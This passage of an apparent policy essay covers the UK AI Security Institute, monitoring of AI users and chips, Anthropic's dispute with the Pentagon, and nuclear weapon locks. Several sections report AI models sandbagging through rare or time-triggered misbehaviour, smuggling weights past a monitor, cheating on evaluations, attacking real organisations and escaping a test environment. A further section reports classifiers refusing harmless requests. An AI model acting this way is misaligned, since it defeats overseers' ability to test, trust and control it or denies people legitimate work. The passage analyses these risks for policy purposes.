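The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published three months after the change of name, added two subjects. One was criminal misuse, which fits threat framing well. In one test, researchers wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, gave them to various AI models, and had another model grade each response as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. The test measured whether models would comply, but not whether their advice would have helped a criminal.

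Societal resilience, the other new subject, hardly fits threat framing, because the harms it covers don't require an adversary. The team studies what happens when a whole society comes to depend on AI, for example if people trust it too much, if many AI agents interact and destabilise a market, or if workers lose their jobs. If the institute had taken its new name literally, it would have had little reason to start this work.

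The agenda also had a long section on loss of control. One danger the researchers studied was that a model might copy itself across the internet. They broke self-copying into smaller abilities and built about 50 tasks to test them, using imitation websites and networks. In one task, a model has to smuggle out another model's weights while doing legitimate work, without a third model noticing.

They also planned to study sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability during a test. A model could do this in at least three ways:

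- It could misbehave so rarely that a test with a limited number of attempts would probably miss it.
- It could behave well until a date by which testing is likely to be over.
- It could notice that it is being tested and deliberately do badly.

Looking for sandbagging means treating the model as a possible deceiver, as a counterintelligence officer treats a suspect. But the institute also planned to measure how misaligned models are in the first place, by testing whether they tend to preserve themselves or get round controls.

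Part of the institute's agenda could itself count as capability buildup, although its purpose is measurement. To find out the most a model can do, staff give it better tools and instructions and sometimes train it further. By May 2025 they had built an agent that scored higher than any other known agent on Cybench, a set of hacking problems.

### Counting the institute's posts

The AI Security Institute lists 97 blog posts between February 2024 and 26 October 2026, of which 25 came before the change of name and 72 after it. Sorting each post by its title and short summary gives this result:

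| Main subject | Before the change | March to December 2025 | January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and cyber security | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Alignment | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Social effects | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Tools, partnerships or several subjects | 19 | 13 | 13 |
| **Total** | **25** | **31** | **41** |

Posts on jailbreaks and other safeguard failures count as misuse. Posts on containing or overseeing a model count as loss of control, and those on a model's own tendencies count as alignment. Some choices are debatable. For example, an early post about automating AI research counts as loss of control, although it is mainly about forecasts.

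Posts on misuse rose from 2 to 20 after the change, and posts on loss of control and alignment together rose from 2 to 18. The misuse figures overstate the growth of that work, because three early posts reported general tests of models that included misuse. If those three were counted as misuse posts, the share of posts on misuse would have risen from 20 to 28 percent. The combined share on loss of control and alignment rose from 8 to 25 percent.

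The early numbers are small, and a post about a year's research counts the same as a short announcement, so these percentages are a poor guide to budgets. They are still hard to reconcile with the Center for AI Policy's fear. The institute also continued its social research, with studies of how AI models persuade people, whether chatbots misinform voters and how much AI helps office workers.

Nine of the 13 misuse posts in 2026 were about cyber security, at a time when models were quickly getting better at hacking. That fits with the institute responding to a real danger. Alignment posts rose from one to six. Researchers had better ways to catch a model misbehaving by 2026, so this rise also fits the idea that institutions study what they can measure.

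Some of the alignment findings about what models would do by themselves came from security tests designed to measure what a criminal could do with them. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations. Later that summer or in September, it disclosed that its AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or a supplier that the target trusts.

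The incident also confirms that testing dangerous abilities can be dangerous. The institute strengthened the security of its test environment afterwards and said more work was needed.

### The Alignment Project

The institute's largest investment in alignment came after it dropped "safety" from its name. On 19 February 2026 it announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, for 60 research projects. The fund stood at £27 million, so the average grant was at most £450,000. The fund's backers include the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences.

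The institute opened its earlier grant programme in October 2024, under its old name, to fund research on the safety of AI in society. The programme made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, so it spent at most £4 million. The later programme, which began under the new security name, was several times larger and dealt with alignment directly.

The Alignment Project pays outside researchers, so it is easier to end than a permanent team. But a government interested only in criminals and hostile states would not have started it.

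### GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre

The institute has close ties to GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Adam Beaumont, who had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Experts from the NCSC, the part of GCHQ that advises the public and companies on computer security, work with the institute on safeguards. The two bodies have written about how to report flaws in those safeguards and how defenders can use advanced AI.

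If Bigo's account of security is right, an agency's recruits and partners shape its work more than its name does. Beaumont's appointment therefore looks like a better test than the change of name of whether the institute would keep working on alignment. Alignment work continued under Beaumont. The institute awarded its 60 alignment grants, tested several Anthropic models for misalignment, and studied whether AI models would sabotage safety research. This may be because of staff who had joined earlier, such as Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, who had led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. As interim director, Beaumont may also have had neither the time nor the wish to change what they were doing.

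Like the NSA, GCHQ both defends its own country's computers and breaks into foreign ones. The institute could give it early knowledge of what new models can do and how to get round their safeguards. Nobody has shown that GCHQ has used such knowledge for attacks, but the institute's ties to GCHQ's defensive arm do not rule this out.

By November 2026 the institute had two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, and had moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which works closely with the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the move in July. The Cabinet Office took over general AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the civil service at the same time, so this was not a transfer to a security agency.

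### Secrecy and publication

The institute admits that it can't publish all of its methods and objectives because some of its work is sensitive. Its 2025 agenda did not describe its research on sensitive science, the area most relevant to biological weapons. It has since published some findings on biology. In October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous material from a biological model's training data was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. The institute could warn developers and governments about this weakness without giving attackers instructions.

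Overall, the institute has published more since it changed its name. Its blog averaged about two posts a month before February 2025 and more than three afterwards. It has reported on the hacking abilities of leading American models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After the White House told the US centre in June 2026 to pause its public reports, the British government became a better public source on the dangers of American models than the American government.

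### Money and influence in Britain and the United States

Published comparisons of the two bodies' budgets differ because they use different American figures. Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times that of the US centre, while the ABC News story put the British budget at about eight times the American one. At the exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £66 million is about $89 million.

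| American figure | Amount | British budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Regular allocation and half of a two-year loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| Regular allocation only | $10 million | 8.9 |

Transformer's ratio uses the first figure. ABC News used the regular allocation, but its ratio implies a British budget of about $80 million, so ABC may have used a different exchange rate or rounded down. Neither ratio includes the extra £120 million. Both ratios also overstate the difference between the two governments, because the NSA and the American national laboratories do related work under other budgets.

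The British institute also seems to have more influence on companies than the US centre does. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited the institute with finding several weaknesses and the US centre with none. The US centre may have reported weaknesses privately, so these credits are better evidence of visibility than of skill.

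The institute's influence at home partly depended on one person, Jade Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) said that she was giving up both full-time posts for personal reasons but would stay on as the institute's vice-chair and advise the government's AI taskforce on security.

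Twenty-one months after it put "security" in its name, the institute still had the prime minister's attention, and it was most prominent for a warning about AI systems themselves. On 30 November, Andy Burnham asked it to publish a letter in which its directors had briefed him about loss of control over AI. They warned that AI that improves itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported. Burnham then proposed an international agreement under which people would always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

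### Why the results differed

Neither body can compel companies to cooperate, so legal powers do not explain the difference. British law also gives the institute no better protection than the other body has. Burnham's government moved it to another department in a general reorganisation, and a later government could close or silence it.

Expertise doesn't explain much either, because both bodies had respected alignment researchers. But the British researchers had more colleagues and a more stable organisation. The US centre lost two directors in 2026 alone. The British institute changed directors too, but Hogarth and Irving had been there since before the name change, and the institute continued through two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party.

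OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so British officials have less reason than American ones to hide a weakness in the companies' models, which would embarrass an industry that Washington wants to promote. Britain also has less hope of winning a race for superintelligence. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. With less to gain from a race, Britain has a stronger national interest in common rules. But its interest is mixed, since the same October package put another £60 million into a fund for British AI companies.

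The threats that the two bodies described also differed more than their names did. The US centre's mission refers to adversaries' AI systems and to foreign regulation of American companies. Kyle spoke of criminals and of people who would use AI against British institutions, but the announcement did not name a rival country. The difference matters because a government has reason to hurry if it fears that a rival might win, while concern about criminals gives it reason to test safeguards.

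Control over publication best explains why the UK institute kept reporting on American models after the US centre stopped. British ministers, unlike the White House, let their institute publish and sometimes asked it to. Money and staff better explain the difference in research, since an institute with more than 100 technical staff can add a criminal misuse team without taking people from alignment. If that is right, security work is most likely to crowd out alignment in a small institution with a fixed budget, such as the US centre. But the comparison covers only two countries, which differ in many other ways.

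### The network drops "safety" too

Ten members, including Britain and the United States, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. By February 2026 the network had also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which does not mention security.

The network chose a name that describes a method, which members can share even if they disagree about the danger. If threat framing were the only reason officials were dropping the word "safety", "security" would have been the obvious replacement. The choice fits the explanation that public bodies prefer what they can measure, although diplomats may just have wanted a name that the Trump administration would accept.

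The name is also a poor guide to what the members test. In July 2025, when the group was still called a network of safety institutes, they published a joint exercise testing whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or created cyber security threats. Australia's institute has kept "safety" in its name, and in May 2026 it agreed to work with the British institute on how to evaluate AI.

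## Monitoring AI users, chips and data centres

Government institutes test AI models, but they don't see what customers later do with them. Developers see this because every question to a commercial chatbot passes through their computers. Chip makers and cloud computing companies have other records that a security agency might want. If threat framing leads to surveillance in AI policy, it should affect what these companies watch or what the law makes them report.

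By late 2026, American developers were widely monitoring their customers, but mostly under their own rules. Several tools that would involve the government were still proposals.

| Tool | Who sees what | Authority | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning of conversations | The developer sees requests and replies | Terms of service | Routine |
| Identity checks | The developer sees identity documents or company details | The developer's own rules | In use for some sensitive abilities |
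| Customer checks by cloud companies | The cloud company would identify foreign customers and report some AI training to the Commerce Department | A draft rule from January 2024 | Unfinished when Biden left office, prospects unclear |
| Chip location checks | The exporter and the Commerce Department would learn where exported chips are | The Chip Security Act | Under negotiation in Congress |
| Incident reports to a security agency | The agency would see reports, documents and the model itself | A new law | A researcher's proposal |

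### What developers watch

Anthropic protects the commercial version of its model Claude in three ways, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, scans for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes, and requires customers to accept a list of forbidden uses.

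Scanning usually relies on a classifier, a smaller model that reads the request and the reply and estimates how likely they are to be dangerous. If the score is high, the system can block the reply or pass the conversation to a human reviewer. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that one such filter, trained to block help with chemical and biological weapons, raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests. Nearly all the people refused would be harmless, because dangerous users, like terrorists, are rare.

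The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches applies to the government, so it does not restrict a company that reads messages on its own servers. Federal law lets communications providers voluntarily give officials customers' messages in a life-threatening emergency, and investigators with a warrant can demand them. The government can therefore obtain records created by private scanning that no official ordered.

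Monitoring AI users has also caught real adversaries. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had shut down a spying campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. But developers also scan for reasons unrelated to foreign enemies. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer some conversations to the police if a user seemed about to hurt someone. Developers would also want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity even if they had no interest in national security.

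Anthropic monitors Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, much less closely than the public version. According to the court, Claude Gov's monitoring system records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The military's contract forbids certain uses, but Anthropic can't technically enforce the ban or directly see what the military does with the model.

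Safeguards can also obstruct public servants. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts, and Anthropic had to arrange suitable access for the agency's public health work.

Checking customers' identities can reduce the need for such refusals. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity with a government document before they can use some advanced models through its API. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic restricted its hacking-capable Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. Better identity records would have let Anthropic respond more narrowly to the June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but they would also have given the company, and potentially the government, a list of customers by nationality.

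### Cloud customers and exported chips

The US government has tried since 2021 to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Trump signed the first order that January, on his last full day in office, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Biden's 2023 order extended the effort to AI, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule. It would have required cloud companies to collect foreign customers' names, addresses and payment details, and to tell the department when one of those customers trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

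Biden left office before the rule was final, and Trump revoked the 2023 order but not the one from 2021. Presidents of both parties had described a foreign threat and told the same department to act on it, yet four years after the first order, cloud companies still had no such duty. Threat framing doesn't reliably lead to surveillance, even of foreigners, who can't vote.

Legislators have pushed harder to monitor exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make exporters of advanced AI chips show that nobody has smuggled them to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and lets it choose between methods such as periodic inspections and location signals. Rehman, who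 admits having no legal expertise, thinks that the deadline is too long and that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear arms control.

A location signal can work by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have signed. Because nothing travels faster than light, the time *t* between question and answer sets a limit on the distance *d*:

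*d* ≤ *ct*/2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Dubai gets the chip's answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow answer proves little, since the network may be congested, but it gives officials a reason to ask questions.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Its member Nvidia privately disagreed, according to Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster said Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request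 to confirm the account.

In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news story on the website of Senator Banks' office, predicted that the bill would join the Senate's annual defence bill. This was still under negotiation in mid-November, and the final text was due in December.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, says location signals would protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". This is largely right about the signal itself, which shows officials roughly where a chip is, not what it is computing or for whom. But the Senate version goes further. According to *Chip Security Act*, a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the Commerce Department would spend up to a year studying additional methods, including "workload verification", which checks what kind of work a chip does. The department could make such methods compulsory within two years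 of finishing the study. Congress would at least receive an unclassified report first, giving the public more warning than it had of the NSA's telephone programme.

Fear of China drives this bill, and the safety campaign has adopted the same language. The Action Fund says that "America's AI advantage depends on controlling our chips". Three years earlier, its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety, warned of a danger to all humanity.

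### Reporting incidents to a security agency

A proposal from 2025 would watch the developers themselves. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, calls for a law with the following steps:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger.
2. If anything later weakens a claim in that argument, the developer tells a government agency within 24 hours.
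3. The agency coordinates an emergency response if one is needed.
4. It investigates the cause, with extensive access to the model and its documents, and can require every relevant developer to make improvements.

A developer may claim that its model can't help a programmer with no security training break into a realistic network. If a customer then uses the model to do this, the developer must report an incident even if the customer did no harm. Ortega defends this requirement by comparing it with practice in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, where regulators also collect reports of near misses. The comparison depends on the scale of the possible harm, which Ortega puts at thousands of deaths or more within months.

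Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the proposal covers loss of control as well as misuse. It would mainly expose companies to scrutiny, although investigating misuse would probably require some customers' records. Its main gap, which became visible later, is that it deals with publicly released models, whereas the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an internal test. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use too.

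The joint guidance that the US centre, the NSA and CISA issued that October also covers reporting, but it doesn't give any agency the powers in Ortega's third and fourth steps.

### Bostrom's argument for wide surveillance

The tools described so far monitor customers of particular companies, chips in particular places or a handful of developers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers monitoring everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

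Bostrom's leading example is a world in which nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from ordinary materials. Such a world would be in grave danger under what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features:

- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No effective global government exists to make states cooperate.
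- People have a wide range of motives, so that at least a few would cause destruction even at a cost to themselves.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves this condition. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population. Bostrom considers four ways to prevent this: restricting the technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To illustrate such policing, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings, and human officers would check them when it detected something suspicious.

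The case for such extreme measures is that ordinary policing tolerates some failures, and a few would be enough for catastrophe if nuclear weapons were easy to make. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, a world of 8 billion people would contain 800 such people. Police who stopped 99 percent of them would miss 8, each able to destroy a city.

Bostrom's argument is conditional, and gives a reason for surveillance that other reasons may outweigh. He doesn't say that the hypothesis is true or that governments should build the system now. The most serious reason against surveillance is that a government able to watch everyone could make its rule permanent, which might be as bad as the disaster the surveillance was meant to prevent. Bostrom recognises this danger, and accepts that even a system kept on standby creates a risk that someone will switch it on.

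Another objection is that nobody can look into the urn, so an official can always say that the next invention might be black. If the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify any power. The argument therefore needs some test of how likely the danger is, which Bostrom's thought experiment can't provide.

For AI, the best objection to Bostrom's argument for surveillance may be that narrower controls are available. Governments keep smallpox at two sites rather than watching every biologist, and they could watch data centres rather than people so long as the most dangerous AI models need large numbers of special chips. This would work less well as dangerous models become cheaper to build. Bostrom's argument also does little to justify existing surveillance. It supports nearly complete surveillance in a world with a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys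 the civilisation that invents it, and a company that scans only its own customers would miss far too many people. Cameras on people would also do little about a misaligned model.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

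That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop them as well. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the military.

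Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that one threat treated the company as a danger to the country and the other treated it as essential. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the formal designation followed in early March.

The two sides disagreed about what "lawful" would allow. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). But Amodei noted that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil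 liberties groups, described how much data the department and other agencies collect in a brief supporting the company.

Total Information Awareness also aimed to combine scattered records. A model like Claude could make this practical without a new programme that Congress could close. However, there is no public evidence that the department planned to use Claude this way, and the dispute may have been mostly about who sets the terms.

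Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which disagreed.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, by Judge Rita Lin | 25 September 2026, by an appeals court, 2–1 |
| Result | Unlawful retaliation for criticism | Within the defense secretary's authority |
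| Position in late November | Designation cancelled | Designation in force, request for rehearing pending |

Lin found that the government had abandoned its main claim, that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude after delivery. The government also conceded that the model was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are hard to inspect. That left only officials' distrust of the company, which they based on its criticism in the press. The department had also kept negotiating a contract after declaring the company a risk. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic. Lin entered final judgment and cancelled the risk designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

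The appeals court in Washington thought the department's worry was reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That is a good reason not to buy a model, but a weaker reason to class its maker with saboteurs. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

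On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Department of War has stopped using Anthropic's products.

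Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the military's classified networks. It at first accepted the department's terms, but added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff, Scientific American reported. These additions restored some of the limits that Anthropic had lost its contract for defending.

Two groups on opposite sides of the case object to leaving such limits to a company. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, says a contractor should not have a "private veto over lawful operations". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic, argues in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that privacy should not depend on closed negotiations between the military and an AI company. It wants Congress to pass a law. A statute would address both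 objections because it would bind every supplier and come from elected officials.

If Lin is right, officials used a power meant for saboteurs against a domestic critic. This function creep supports one part of the argument about capability buildup. But Amodei uses threat framing as freely as the Pentagon does, and it didn't lead Anthropic to accept domestic surveillance. In the statement refusing that surveillance, he also referred to the "existential importance" of using AI to defeat autocratic adversaries and supported foreign intelligence work.

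### Has misuse monitoring displaced alignment research?

No leading AI developer is known to publish separate figures for its spending on misuse monitoring and on alignment research. Staff numbers don't give a clear split either, because companies define "safety" differently and many engineers work on both. Outsiders therefore can't directly measure whether misuse monitoring crowds out alignment research.

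The companies' safety frameworks, which set out what dangers they test for and how they will respond, offer indirect evidence that attention to misalignment grew alongside attention to misuse. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set thresholds for dangerous abilities such as hacking. In February 2025 the company added a section on deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control, and expanded it that September.

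OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets thresholds and required safeguards for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, and for AI that improves itself, but it puts the risks of a model hiding its abilities during tests or undermining safeguards in a category for further research. Threat framing could explain the difference, but so could misuse being easier to measure.

Monitoring may compete with research for computing power, since every conversation a company scans uses some. The filter that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2025 increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent, but a version from January 2026 added only about 1 percent. If that result holds for other filters, monitoring need not take much from research. Monitoring and research also share methods, because a system that detects a criminal's instructions can be adapted to detect a model acting against its user's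 wishes.

The clearest case of a company cutting back on alignment is OpenAI, which promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new alignment team in July 2023 and dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had jointly led the team, said safety had come second to products, and didn't blame misuse monitoring or national security. Comparing the computing time and staff a company gave to each kind of work before and after it took on a security contract would be a much better test of whether security work displaces alignment.

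### Monitoring to verify an agreement

Chip and data-centre monitoring could also help countries slow down together. In the arms race game, inspections would make each country more confident that the other was holding back. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than research.

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors might check whether developers were complying with a limit on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would test whether it matched the fingerprints on a sample of chips. Governments would also track who owned advanced chips so inspectors knew where to look.

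Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors picked *k* chips at random from a large stock, their chance of finding at least one would be:

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 1 percent of the chips are involved and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one of those involved is about 95 percent. A fingerprint need not reveal the model or its users' conversations, so in principle a country could prove that it was keeping to a limit without giving away its secrets. Engineers would still have to build hardware that both governments trusted, which is difficult when each suspects the other of tampering.

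The Chip Security Act would create some of the necessary technology, but it covers only exported chips. Washington would learn where those chips were without giving Beijing any information about the chips in American data centres. For an agreement, each side would have to accept inspection by the other or by a body they both trusted. A tracking system that only Washington can read might even make such inspections harder to agree on, if Chinese officials came to see location checks as an American weapon.

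## What security framing has gained for AI safety

Defenders of security framing say it persuades governments that ignore other arguments. The Trump administration is their best example. It revoked Biden's AI order, and Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Yet in May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the US centre test their models before release.

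Critics can accept all this and still ask what AI safety gained, because a government may test models, secure them and pass laws about them without doing anything about systems that pursue the wrong aims.

### The testing agreements of May 2026

The agreements cover testing before and after release, and related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements under Biden, and the centre renegotiated these to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. Chris Fall, then the centre's director, said that rigorous measurement was essential to understanding frontier AI "and its national security implications".

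Officials became alarmed about hacking. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes Anthropic's Mythos as the first model to cause panic, and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it. Some officials wanted the government to see new models before release, but without the power to block them. The companies cooperated partly because they hoped to avoid harsher measures. The White House still regarded beating China as an "existential priority".

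As with the NSA's new power, the danger itself may explain the agreements better than framing does. It is easier to show a sceptical official that a model can find software flaws than that it has bad aims. The agreements are therefore better evidence that a visible danger can change minds than that the word "security" can.

The Commerce Department said the purpose of access before release was to assess capabilities and improve AI security, and didn't mention alignment. But testing for misalignment also requires such access. The British institute used it to study whether Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research. The US centre could do the same, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the White House paused the centre's public reports a month later.

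Pressure for outside checks has grown since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This intelligence-led effort will have contributed to alignment if the auditors examine how models behave when nobody is misusing them.

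### What security agencies know

AI companies can't run some safety tests without a government's help. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so a company can't freely collect the material for a good test. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting since 2024. It also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. In a trial on several hundred artificial questions, the filter caught about 95 percent of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Real users ask more varied questions, so it will make more mistakes in practice.

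A bill called the ATOMIC Act would turn this kind of work into a national programme. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories would test the largest models from developers such as OpenAI, xAI and Meta, Deseret News (2026) reported in August. The bill's subject is nuclear risk, but the tests would also look for deceptive behaviour and unpredictable actions in high-stakes settings, according to *Rep. Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act to Strengthen AI Nuclear Security*, published by her office. Both can be signs of misalignment. A laboratory with a nuclear mandate might look for them only in conversations about nuclear weapons, but scientists could try the same methods for detecting deception on other subjects.

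Intelligence agencies also know how foreign spies work. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that the NSA help AI developers and data centres detect threats to model weights, as it already does for other industries. It also recommends gathering more intelligence about Chinese AI. Better information might prevent another false alarm like the missile gap, though in the race models an accurate report that a rival is close behind can make matters worse.

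Protecting a model's weights is the clearest case of a security measure that also helps guard against loss of control. Suppose the weights fill a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the machines that hold them can send out only 10 million bits a second. A complete copy would take just over nine days to send. The security team would have that long to notice the transfer, whether a spy is stealing the model or the model is trying to copy itself elsewhere. But limiting the transfer rate doesn't help anyone understand why a model would try to leave, and it doesn't prevent harm the model can cause without leaving.

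### Locks on nuclear weapons

In late 1960, several members of Congress toured NATO air bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They saw American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft that were ready to take off, in one case with a single young American soldier on guard. Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, developed a lock for the warheads, called a permissive action link. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

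A permissive action link keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters a code. A thief who spent ten seconds on each attempt could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. Later versions had longer codes and shut down after a few wrong attempts. A thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code in ten attempts.

Many commanders disliked the locks because a lost code or a broken mechanism could leave them with useless weapons in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, which would have defeated the locks' purpose. The Air Force has disputed this. The Navy's missile submarines had no comparable lock until the 1990s.

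No thief or rogue officer has ever set off an American nuclear weapon, but none had before 1962 either, so the record can't show how much the locks helped. Still, they closed an obvious gap at a time when thousands of American weapons were in Europe.

The coded locks could not protect weapons from fire or impact in accidents, such as when bombs fell on Spain in 1966. Sandia's engineers solved that problem separately, with "strong links" that block electricity from the detonators unless they receive a particular signal, and "weak links" that fail early in a fire and disable the weapon. The first bombs with the full system entered service in 1977, fifteen years after Kennedy's order. In 1990 a panel of physicists was still pressing Congress to improve the safety of older weapons.

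The institution that built the locks on nuclear warheads eventually dealt with accidents, but it dealt with misuse much sooner. AI policy could likewise address misuse well before alignment. The AI problem is also harder because an AI system, unlike a warhead, might find a way around its own safeguards.

### The Nunn-Lugar programme

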